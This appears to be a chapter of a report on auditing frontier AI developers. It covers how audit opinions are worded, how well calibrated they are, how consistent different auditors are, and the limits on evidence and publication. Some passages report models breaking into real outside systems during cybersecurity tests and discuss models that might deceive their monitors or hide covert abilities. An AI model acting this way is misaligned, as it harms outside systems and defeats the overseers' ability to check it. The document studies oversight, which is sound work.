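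Suppose someone uses a Northfield model to help plan an attack a month after a clean audit. A member of the public who thought the audit guaranteed that this could not happen expected too much, and clearer wording would help prevent that misunderstanding. It was reasonable to expect the auditor to object to a dangerously weak safety promise, but the auditor had agreed to check only whether Northfield kept its promises. Broader criteria would help with this problem. If the auditor missed an untested release that ordinary sampling would have caught, it did the job badly, and discipline or better training would help.

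Explaining the responsibilities of managers and auditors in an audit report may achieve little on its own. *The ISA 700 Auditor's Report and the Audit Expectation Gap* (Gold, Gronewold and Pott, 2012) reports an experiment in which auditors, financial analysts and students in Germany received either a full report with these explanations or only the opinion. Auditors and the other readers disagreed about the auditor's responsibilities even when they received the explanations.

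AI evaluators already use similar disclaimers. The forum post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* quotes the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, as saying that its evaluations are "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety". The post argues that evaluators have reversed the burden of proof, because development continues until someone shows that a system is dangerous. This is an objection to policy more than to the evaluations, but there is a real risk that readers will take the absence of a dangerous result as proof of safety.

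Developers can describe outside evaluations just as modestly. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) presents them as "additional evidence" for claims about capabilities and safeguards, but a customer may read them as a general endorsement, which is a much stronger claim.

### Developers' responses to outside evaluations

Casper, Singh and colleagues studied whether developers act on bad results in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026). They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published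 frameworks.

Of the 211 findings, 179 were judged to meet the criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), no specific and proportionate public response from the company was found. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company publicly linked it to the finding.

Developers may have ignored fewer than 86% of the problems, because a company might fix a weakness quietly to avoid attracting attackers or admitting fault. If developers had silently fixed half of the 154 findings that drew no public response, they would have acted on 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%. A company might also correct a problem during the evaluation, before anyone publishes it. But an announced safeguard may not work, so a public response does not prove that the developer fixed the problem.

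The study shows that outsiders usually cannot confirm whether a company responded. An attorney general who reads about a bypass needs to know whether it still works. An auditor could show this by listing each earlier finding, the company's response and the result of a new test. After comparing AI evaluation with oversight in industries such as food, drugs and transport, the Belfer Center researchers recommend formal mechanisms for response, repair, verification and follow-up.

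These findings came from evaluations rather than audit opinions, and most carried no legal duty. A company might respond more reliably to a signed opinion that a regulator will read. The study's data can't show whether this is true, but few employers published anything in the New York hiring audits, which suggests that a legal requirement without strong enforcement may not be enough.

### Regulators, buyers and insurers

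The same researchers documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or about 19%. Only one case involved binding action. At least in public, policymakers were much more willing to use the results than to compel anyone to act on them. Many governments had few relevant powers during those years, so the figure partly reflects the law as well as how seriously officials took the findings.

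The study did not measure whether buyers chose different models or insurers changed their premiums. No one can measure responses to the Illinois audits yet, because the audit requirement does not begin until 2028. The financial studies are suggestive, but their effect sizes are not reliable forecasts for AI.

AI buyers may depend on auditors more than banks do, because a bank can ask a borrower for private accounts before it makes a loan. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), companies that use AI tools rarely have the developer information they need to evaluate those tools in context. Frontier AI companies largely control what outsiders assess, who pays for the work and which results become public. Such a buyer could learn a lot from a good opinion but would struggle to recognise a poor one.

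Buyers also need a practical way to act. An investor can sell shares within minutes, while a hospital that has built its records system around one model may need a year to replace that model. After an adverse opinion, the hospital might keep the model but switch off its riskiest functions. A researcher who counted only cancelled contracts would miss this response.

Contracts can set the response to an audit opinion in advance. Some loan agreements already treat a going-concern opinion as a breach, which gives the lender the right to renegotiate or demand repayment. Northfield's customers could reserve the right to leave without penalty after an adverse opinion, and its insurer could exclude losses from any safeguard the auditor could not test. Such clauses would make the opinion matter more, but also give Northfield a stronger reason to press its auditor for a better one.

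Researchers will have trouble measuring how audit opinions affect decisions even when the data arrive. Six developers each publishing one audit a year would produce only 60 opinions in ten years. If one in ten were unfavourable, researchers would have six cases, spread across models and years that differed in many other ways. They could learn more by asking buyers and insurers to record their plans before reading an opinion and their actions afterwards.

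## Wording confidence and checking its calibration

Suppose Northfield's auditor writes that the company's safeguards are "unlikely" to fail seriously in 2029. One insurer takes this to mean a 5% chance and offers cover, while another takes it to mean 30% and refuses. If the safeguards then fail, the auditor can reply that unlikely things sometimes happen, and nobody can show that the opinion was wrong.

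### How people read probability words

In March 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A State Department official later asked Sherman Kent, one of the senior analysts responsible, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent recounts that he then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

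Kent wanted to give each term a fixed meaning, such as 75% for "probable", give or take about 12 points. Some colleagues, whom he called "poets", thought numbers would make a judgement look more exact than it was. Their concern was reasonable, since few analysts can tell a 60% chance from a 65% one. But a range can be as wide as the evidence requires, and even a loose estimate such as "between 1% and 10%" is more informative to an insurer than "unlikely".

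Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested how readers interpret defined probability terms in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*. The panel (IPCC) uses "very likely" for a chance of at least 90% and "very unlikely" for a chance of at most 10%. The researchers asked 223 people what probabilities these words conveyed in sentences from IPCC reports. Readers tended to choose numbers closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their answers also differed widely, partly in line with their existing views on climate change. A follow-up by Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) found the same tendency towards 50% in 25 samples from 24 countries. Printing the numerical range beside the word brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

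Numerical ranges help readers most when they appear next to the words they define. For *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues showed 924 people statements that used the standard probability terms of American intelligence agencies. Readers' interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time when they saw only the words, and 66% of the time when the range followed each word in brackets. Putting the ranges behind a link or in a pop-up did not help much, so a glossary at the back of an AI audit report probably would not either.

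Expressing confidence in words instead of numbers also loses information that the author had. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts of geopolitical events to the ranges that common probability words cover, and the rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. The forecasters were answering questions whose answers soon became known, so the result may not carry over to an auditor who has no feedback and only a rough idea of the risk.

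### The IPCC and American intelligence scales

The IPCC and the American intelligence agencies both publish definitions of their terms. The agencies' definitions are in a directive called ICD 203.

| IPCC term | Chance | ICD 203 term | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
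| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

An event with a 15% chance is "very unlikely" to an intelligence analyst but "unlikely" to a climate scientist. An AI auditor who used these terms without naming the scale would leave readers to guess the probabilities.

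Neither scale suits catastrophes, because the lowest IPCC term covers both a 1% chance and a one-in-a-million chance, and the lowest ICD 203 term goes no lower than 1%. For an insurer facing a possible loss of $1 billion, a 1% chance means an expected loss of $10 million, and a one-in-a-million chance means $1,000. An auditor of safeguards against biological weapons would need either numbers or several more terms for probabilities below 1%.

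The IPCC also grades its confidence in a finding, separately from the likelihood of the event. It chooses one of five levels, from "very low" to "very high", based on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and on how far experts agree. The IPCC says these levels are not probabilities. It generally states a likelihood only when its confidence is high or very high, and otherwise gives the confidence level alone. ICD 203 makes a similar distinction and forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

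Northfield's auditor could follow both practices by writing: "We estimate a 1% to 5% chance that a bypass will stay open for more than three days in 2029. We have low confidence in this estimate because it is based on two bypasses in one year." An insurer would then know that another year of records could change the estimate a lot. If the auditor instead raised the range to 10–20% to allow for the limited evidence, the insurer could not tell whether the risk was moderate and well understood or small and poorly understood.

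### How readers understand assurance wording

Accountants rarely put a number on "reasonable assurance", but the manual of the United States Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, tells auditors to plan for 95% assurance. When Epstein and Geiger (1994) surveyed American investors for *Investor Views of Audit Assurance*, about 47% wanted absolute assurance that accounts contained no material errors, and about 70% wanted the same assurance about fraud. They were describing what they wanted from an audit, so the survey does not show how they would have read "reasonable".

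In *What Is "Substantial Doubt"?*, Ponemon and Raghunandan (1994) asked directly about another phrase, the "substantial doubt" that American auditors express in going-concern warnings. Auditors and several groups of readers, including bankers and judges, attached different probabilities to it. Most companies that receive this warning survive, but that alone doesn't show that auditors exaggerate. A 90% survival rate would match the auditors' prediction if "substantial doubt" means a 10% chance of failure, but would show that they warn far too readily if it means 50%.

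Experimental evidence is mixed on whether readers distinguish limited from reasonable assurance. Hodge, Subramaniam and Stewart (2009), in *Assurance of Sustainability Reports*, found that readers considered a sustainability report more reliable if someone had checked it, but that the level of assurance made no clear difference by itself. Reasonable assurance inspired more confidence mainly when it came from a large accounting firm instead of a specialist consultant. Readers seem to have relied on the firm's name to interpret the level, which would put small specialist firms that know AI well at a disadvantage.

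Some professional readers may view a company less favourably because it has only limited assurance. In *Does the Level of Assurance Statement on Environmental Disclosure Affect Investor Assessment?* (2018), Rivière-Giordano, Giordano-Spring and Cho found that French financial analysts gave more favourable recommendations to a company with no assurance on its environmental report than to one with a low level of assurance. Perhaps the analysts wondered why the company had not paid for more. A small AI developer that volunteers for a two-week audit could face the same suspicion.

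The effect of the negative phrasing is harder to isolate. In practice, auditors always do less work when they use it, so a reader who trusts a negative conclusion less may be responding to the list of procedures. An experimenter would have to describe identical work in both reports and change only the final sentence. There are good reasons to dislike the phrase anyway. "Nothing came to our attention that causes us to believe that Northfield did not comply" contains two negatives, and an auditor who had looked at nothing could sign it truthfully. "We checked 10 of 200 access requests and found no missing sign-offs" is shorter and lets the reader judge how strong the evidence is.

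### Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has rated the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment several times since 2025. These ratings come from the developer rather than an auditor, but they show what happens when a widely read verdict is only one or two undefined words.

| Date | Most capable models covered | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
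| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

The August report defines its other terms carefully. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by Mowshowitz, quotes the report's definition of misalignment. A computation inside a model is misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's public description of how the model should behave), and if it could plausibly affect the output. The report also distinguishes misalignment that appears across many kinds of input from misalignment limited to particular contexts. It describes risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.

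That last definition describes a quantity, which could in principle have a unit and a time period. But Mowshowitz sees no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium", and calls the conclusion "kind of vibey". He would rate the risk at least "low" and leans towards "medium". Without definitions, he and Anthropic cannot tell whether they disagree about the danger or only about the word. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic's "low" was right, but they likewise cannot tell whether they agree with Anthropic about the danger or only about the word.

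Anthropic attributed the increase to recent disclosures that models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. But Anthropic added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", and that it had raised the rating because it was less certain. The report includes a review by one of Anthropic's models, which had access to internal discussions. According to that review, senior staff had argued on both sides and the decision was "genuinely contested inside the company".

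Anthropic's explanation of the change suggests that the company had become less sure of an estimate that had hardly moved. Someone who saw only the headline could reasonably conclude instead that its models had become more dangerous. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described the change in roughly those terms, and also reported that it followed the cybersecurity incidents. Under the IPCC's approach, Anthropic could have kept "very low" and lowered its stated confidence. It did something similar elsewhere in the report, which Axios quotes as saying that the company was "less confident in this assessment" of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in capability.

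Raising the rating was still defensible. If risk means expected harm, doubt about an estimate can raise the risk. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, then sees a one in ten chance that its whole argument is mistaken and the real figure is 2%. The overall chance becomes 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2%, or 0.29%, almost three times as high. Readers would learn more from the two estimates and the chance of error than from the word "low".

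How much the wording changes is a poor guide to how much the risk changes. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reported that the risk had risen but still graded it "very low". In August, the grade changed even though Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported the old one. If "very low" meant below 0.1%, a move to "low" could reflect a rise from 0.09% to 0.11% or from 0.001% to 0.9%.

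The third main claim in Anthropic's report is that severe, unknown misalignment across a wide range of inputs is "very unlikely". The headings in its contents list give four lines of evidence for this, which make such misalignment "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "unlikely". Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose each would by itself reduce an even chance to 25%, which is odds of 1 to 3. Together they would give odds of 1 to 81, or about 1.2%. But if all four fail whenever a model can hide its intentions, they count as little more than one reason, and the chance stays near 25%. As Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic concedes that many of the report's claims would fail if the models had strong covert abilities. Readers cannot tell from the wording how much Anthropic allowed for this.

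Mowshowitz also points out that the eighth claim rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". He argues that if this risk is part of the total, the total cannot be "very low". His argument is sound as long as both ratings use "low" in the same sense, which can only be settled by defining the terms.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster says they will. If an auditor gives each of many claims a 5% chance of failing, about one in twenty should fail. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* uses the idea more loosely in considering whether a developer's report is calibrated about its evidence. Reviewers can judge that by reading the argument, but checking calibration in the strict sense requires a record of forecasts and outcomes.

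The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures how far forecasts were from what happened. The scorer records each outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, takes the difference from the forecast probability, squares it and averages the results:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(forecast − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster has a Brier score of 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose an auditor gives each of 40 claims a 5% chance of failing, and six fail. Each failure adds (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025, and each of the other 34 claims adds 0.05² = 0.0025. The total is 5.5, so the score is 5.5 ÷ 40 = 0.1375. An auditor who had said 15% for every claim would have scored 0.1275.

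| Forecast chance of failure | Claims that failed | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for all 40 claims | 6 of 40 | 0.1375 |
| 15% for all 40 claims | 6 of 40 | 0.1275 |
| 5% for 20 claims, 25% for the other 20 | 1 of 20, and 5 of 20 | 0.1175 |

The second auditor is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a customer choose between claims, because it gives every claim the same probability. The third is just as well calibrated and also shows customers which claims are less likely to be true. A regulator that rewarded only calibration would have no reason to prefer the third auditor. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to distinguish between claims, and an auditor gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes.

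If each of the first auditor's claims really had a 5% chance of failing, and the failures were independent, six or more would fail only about 1.4% of the time, so six failures are unlikely to be bad luck. But one faulty set of test questions could make all six claims fail, which would be evidence of a single mistake. The regulator should therefore look at the causes before concluding that the auditor is overconfident.

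Forecasters can do well when someone tracks their accuracy. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), Mandel and Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found very good calibration. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, which was worse on the questions that mattered most to policymakers. AI auditors might be similarly underconfident about biological weapons, where a wrong reassurance would harm them most. They might also be too confident that a system is safe, because its developer pays them.

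An auditor can be scored only if someone can tell whether the claim came true. That rules out "the risk is low", the kind of vague claim Cotra objects to. In January 2030, a second auditor could check the claim that "no bypass will stay open for more than three days in 2029".

### Why catastrophes are too rare to score

If auditors give clean opinions on 59 systems and no catastrophe follows, that record is only just enough to rule out a 5% chance of catastrophe per system with 95% confidence (0.95⁵⁹ is about 4.8%), and a 5% chance would be far too high.

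| Failure rate to rule out | Clean outcomes needed | Time needed with six audits a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | About 10 years |
| 1% | 299 | About 50 years |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 500 years |

The calculation is also too optimistic because it treats each year's audit as an independent trial. A developer's models share training methods and staff from year to year, and developers copy each other. A weakness common to all six developers could stay hidden for a decade and then cause several failures in the same month.

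The Brier score works badly for very small probabilities, even with plenty of data. If the true chance is 1%, an auditor who says 0.1% scores worse than one who says 1% by an average of only (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. In the earlier example, saying 5% when the rate was 15% worsened the average score by 0.01, more than a hundred times as much. Yet for most readers, understating the chance of a catastrophe tenfold is the worse mistake. A logarithmic score penalizes such errors more heavily, but mostly when the catastrophe happens.

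Auditors can therefore show that they are well calibrated about ordinary failures, such as missed sign-offs and open bypasses. Readers have to decide how far to trust the same auditors about catastrophes. An auditor with a good record on 500 small claims has at least shown care with evidence, but readers have reason to doubt an auditor's other claims if that record is bad.

### Replications, later defects and incidents

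Auditors can collect outcomes faster by forecasting events more common than disasters. For example, Northfield's auditor could give a 10% chance that a second team, with the same access and one month to work, will break the safeguards on the main chat product. If a regulator arranged such attempts for a random tenth of all claims, it would soon have dozens of results to score the forecasts against. Repeating a test shows whether its finding is stable, but not whether the test was worth running.

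Defects found later are closer to the truth, and the August report contains an example. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on conversations with its outside contractors. About 50,000 people generated roughly 133 million exchanges in that time. According to The Next Web, the setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging, and many of the vendors that supplied the contractors did not screen them well enough to stop a malicious applicant. Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts, and staff who read the most worrying ones found no clear misuse.

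Anthropic then revised its February rating for chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low". The original rating was wrong because the company had not considered the contractor platforms at all. Checking the rating only against whether a disaster had occurred would have missed this error, since none had. Anthropic reasonably inferred that other gaps of this kind were now more likely, and the same inference applies to any assessment by the same team.

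The number of defects found depends on how hard people look. Suppose 10% of an auditor's clean conclusions are wrong, and later checks catch half of the errors. If the auditor had forecast a 5% error rate, it would look perfectly calibrated. If nobody checked its clients again, it would appear to have made no errors at all. Calibration scores based on later defects are comparable between auditors only if someone rechecks every auditor's work with similar effort.

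In financial auditing, the PCAOB's inspectors select some audits each year and judge whether the auditor had enough evidence for the opinion. They found at least one serious shortfall in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and in 39% the next year. A confident, standard opinion can therefore rest on too little work without any reader noticing. Neither figure is an error rate for opinions, because the inspectors pick many audits that look risky and usually did not show that the company's accounts were wrong.

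Readers care most about public incidents, but counts of them are unreliable. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic did not notice that its models had hacked real websites during tests until events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review. Before that review, an auditor scored on known incidents would have received a perfect score. A developer with good monitoring will also report more incidents than one with none, so this scoring would favor auditors whose clients monitor the least.

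### Whether different auditors would agree

If two auditors would give Northfield different opinions on the same evidence, the opinion depends partly on which auditor Northfield hired. The direct way to check is to have both do the same audit. Ho, who had analysed restaurant grades, later arranged a similar test of food inspectors with the health department of King County, Washington, and reported the results in *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017). Pairs of inspectors visited restaurants together and separately recorded what they saw. They disagreed 60% of the time, although they were applying the same code. Inspectors who took part and discussed their differences became more consistent.

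Kitchen inspectors have a detailed code and years of practice that AI auditors lack. But AI auditors can spend months on a question, while inspectors settle one in a minute, so the figure is more a warning about professional judgement in general than an estimate for AI audits.

Raw agreement can also overstate how consistent auditors are. If two auditors each give clean opinions to 90% of companies, chosen independently at random, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which measures the share of possible agreement beyond chance that the auditors achieved. If these two agreed on 88% of companies, kappa would be (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33, which is weak despite the high raw agreement.

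Sustainability ratings show how far apart assessors can drift without common criteria. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon compared the scores that six agencies gave to the same companies. The correlation between two agencies' scores averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, while credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation above 0.9. The researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into common categories to find the source of the disagreement:

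- 56% came from measurement, where agencies assessed the same thing in different ways;
- 38% came from scope, where one agency considered a topic that another left out;
- 6% came from weights, where agencies differed on how much each topic should count.

They also found that an agency with a good opinion of a company overall tended to score it well on individual topics. At Northfield, a team impressed by the safety tests might then judge the access records more kindly. Having different staff assess each claim would reduce this effect.

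Weights account for only a small share, even though debates about ratings often focus on how to combine the parts. If the same holds for AI audits, an agreed way to test safeguards would improve consistency more than a rule for combining findings. The comparison is loose because the rating agencies set their own questions, whereas Illinois auditors will share a statute, though each developer's framework will differ.

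Audits under the Digital Services Act are a closer case, since the auditors apply the same law at the same level of assurance. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how the first audit reports on four platforms dealt with three duties that concern algorithms. EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok.

| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
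|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | EY compared recommendations before and after a change of settings. | EY checked that the setting existed and was easy to reach. | KPMG could not get enough evidence on all the changes to the system during the year. |
| Show minors no adverts based on profiling | EY wrote that it had validated the sorting of users by age, but gave no accuracy figures. | EY accepted the age that users had stated. | KPMG gave no opinion on the broader duty to protect minors, because of an open investigation. |
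| Allow no advert targeting by sensitive personal data | EY checked that advertisers could not select sensitive categories. | EY noted that contracts made the data controller responsible for a campaign's data. | KPMG tested whether the system blocked adverts with banned keywords. |

EY tested recommendation settings more rigorously at YouTube than at Meta's two platforms, so methods differed even within one firm. Only the YouTube test could have revealed a setting that was easy to find but did nothing. EY's reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, although the two services have different users. None of the advertising checks could rule out that a platform used innocent-looking data about people's behaviour to reach, for example, those with an illness.

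Solarova and colleagues also noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted the limits of its work, while thinly supported claims about the other platforms received positive ones. That would be perverse, because an auditor could improve a client's verdict by writing less about what it had failed to check. The evidence is weak, since the study covers only four reports from two firms, and the researchers could not see the confidential annexes, where EY may have given its accuracy figures. TikTok may also have kept worse records. Because each platform had only one auditor, the study shows that methods differed but not that KPMG would have reached a different verdict on YouTube.

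Only repeated audits of the same company could show how often a second audit would reach a different verdict. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), who proposed the AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want developers, insurers and philanthropists to fund independent checks on audit quality. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They estimate that an audit at the lowest level costs $300,000 to $600,000, so repeating twenty would cost $6 million to $12 million. If two of the twenty reached a different verdict, the true rate of disagreement could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

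The new body could learn more for its money by having second teams recheck single claims drawn at random from many audits. To recheck Northfield's claim that its products refuse at least 99% of dangerous requests, the second team should write its own requests, because reusing the first auditor's would repeat any mistakes in them.

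## Missing evidence, redaction and expiry

Suppose Northfield refuses to show its auditor the logs of an internal research model that staff use to write code and customers cannot access. The auditor has complained to the board and found no other way to check how the model behaved. The auditor must still report on whether Northfield kept the promises in its framework during 2028.

### The auditor's choices after a refusal

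| Choice | What the auditor does | How readers may misread it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the scope | Reports only on the public products, with a clean opinion | Northfield passed its audit. |
| Qualify | Gives a favourable opinion except for the possible effects of any breach involving the internal model | The auditor found a small problem. |
| Disclaim | Gives no opinion | Northfield failed, or the auditor did not do its job. |
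| Draw an adverse inference | Treats the refusal as a sign that Northfield has something to hide, and concludes that it broke its promises | The auditor saw proof of a breach. |
| Resign | Leaves without giving an opinion | The two sides fell out over fees. |

Under the ISA 705 table, the auditor chooses between qualifying and disclaiming an opinion based on how much of the framework the missing logs could affect. Narrowing the audit's scope is more tempting than either, because the auditor can give Northfield a clean report and keep it as a client without writing anything false.

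The harm from missing evidence depends on who chooses what to leave out. If Northfield runs ten systems and one has a serious fault, an auditor who examines six at random will miss it 40% of the time. If Northfield knows about the fault and chooses the six, the auditor can miss it every time. The missing evidence may also concern the greatest risks. Apollo Research argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. These risks can also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment.

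ISAE 3000 requires an assurance engagement to have a rational purpose, so an auditor could decline a scope that omits the riskiest systems. An auditor who accepts such a scope should state the limit in the opinion itself (for example, "Northfield's public products"), along with who asked for the exclusion and why, because a customer is unlikely to notice that information in an appendix.

An auditor can sometimes reasonably draw an adverse inference from a refusal to share evidence, but only when the developer has no good reason to refuse. Suppose 10 of 100 developers have broken a promise. Six of those ten refuse to share their logs, and 18 of the 90 honest developers also refuse because they fear leaks. A developer that refuses then has a 25% chance of being in breach (6 ÷ 24), which is worrying but far too low for an adverse opinion. If the auditor offers to read the logs on site without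 copying them, and the same six but only two honest developers still refuse, the chance rises to 75% (6 ÷ 8).

Illinois's Act entitles auditors to the materials they reasonably need, so an auditor refused logs may not need to guess what they contain. The auditor could probably report the refusal itself as a material deviation, and separately state that it could not reach a conclusion on the promises the logs concern.

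A signed assurance from the developer is a poor substitute for records. In its 2025 pilot review, METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on, but METR could not publish the answers at the time. Such a checklist makes the company responsible for specific statements, which has some value if one later proves false, but readers can't hold the company to statements they haven't seen.

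Resignation protects the auditor's reputation, but it is a useful warning to the public only if the contract lets the auditor explain why it left. In METR's early 2026 assessment of four developers, any participating company could also withdraw, and could do so silently until it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers would not have learned of a company that took part and then left.

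### The Digital Services Act disclaimers

In the first cycle of audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, auditors disclaimed an opinion on systemic risk for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The European Commission was already investigating all four. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert links the disclaimers to a position paper from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. The position paper advised auditors, in many cases, to give no conclusion on obligations the Commission was investigating.

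The auditors' stated reason is that the Commission may hold important evidence they have not seen. Albert suspects they also fear legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

The stated reason is weak by itself, because someone outside an audit may always hold relevant evidence. Financial auditors do not usually disclaim an opinion just because a regulator has opened a case. The international standard on emphasis paragraphs includes the uncertain outcome of exceptional regulatory action among the things an auditor can highlight in a clean report. The comparison is imperfect, since the Commission is investigating the same question the auditor must answer. Still, an auditor could reach a conclusion on the evidence it has and warn readers that the Commission may have more.

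According to Albert, Holznagel has argued that the disclaimers have a doubtful legal basis. The dispute is largely about whether an open investigation alone prevents an auditor from reaching reasonable assurance. The Commission had not formally addressed the question by December 2025, and auditors continued to withhold conclusions in the second cycle.

FTI Consulting gave negative conclusions on how X assessed and mitigated systemic risks, even though the Commission had opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over those risks. FTI found basic gaps in X's analysis of its recommendation systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data. X claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but did not produce it.

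FTI gave "no conclusion" on a narrower duty, to preserve the documents behind the risk assessments, because it could not verify that X had kept or even created them. That is a better use of a disclaimer than a general rule about investigations, because readers learn what was missing. FTI could arguably have been harsher, since a company that must keep documents and provide them to regulators on request should be able to show them to its auditor.

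X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk and cited the open investigation as one reason. It then hired BDO, which withheld conclusions on the obligations under investigation. Investigations can outlast several annual audits. In December 2025, two years after opening proceedings, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, but its systemic-risk case was still open. Readers may therefore go for years without an auditor's view on the duties that most concern the regulator.

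Disclaimers can also distort a summary of audit results. Of the 19 services in the first cycle, only X received a negative conclusion on systemic risk. If an analyst excludes the four services with disclaimers, 14 of the remaining 15 (93%) had no negative conclusion. If all four had broken the rules, the true figure would be 14 of 19 (74%). Summaries should therefore report disclaimers separately.

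### Publication terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Auditors can also see evidence that they cannot publish. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, was commercially sensitive. The evaluators would see that information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

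OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its pilot in detail. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo Research's terms.

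| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six staff with employee-like access | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected records; OpenAI decides on requests for more | Six staff for four months, within agreed limits |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them; in METR's November assessment it could redact any non-public information | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
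| What the assessor can disclose about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended significantly on it | What access OpenAI declined, and whether its restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions | How redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
| Other limits on publication | No veto for Anthropic | No results on internal-only models | Nothing based on staff discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |

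The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may be the most serious limit. Transluce's staff will have access to at least one such model and will give their complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If they found that the model deceived its monitors, they would tell the committee but could not include the result in the public report. A reader who saw only good results for released models could easily think that Transluce had found nothing worse.

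Under Apollo Research's rule on staff discussions, if an engineer told Apollo that colleagues often ignored a safety rule, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other proof before publishing the claim. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company influence over some of the evidence that is hardest to find in documents. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limited its conclusions.

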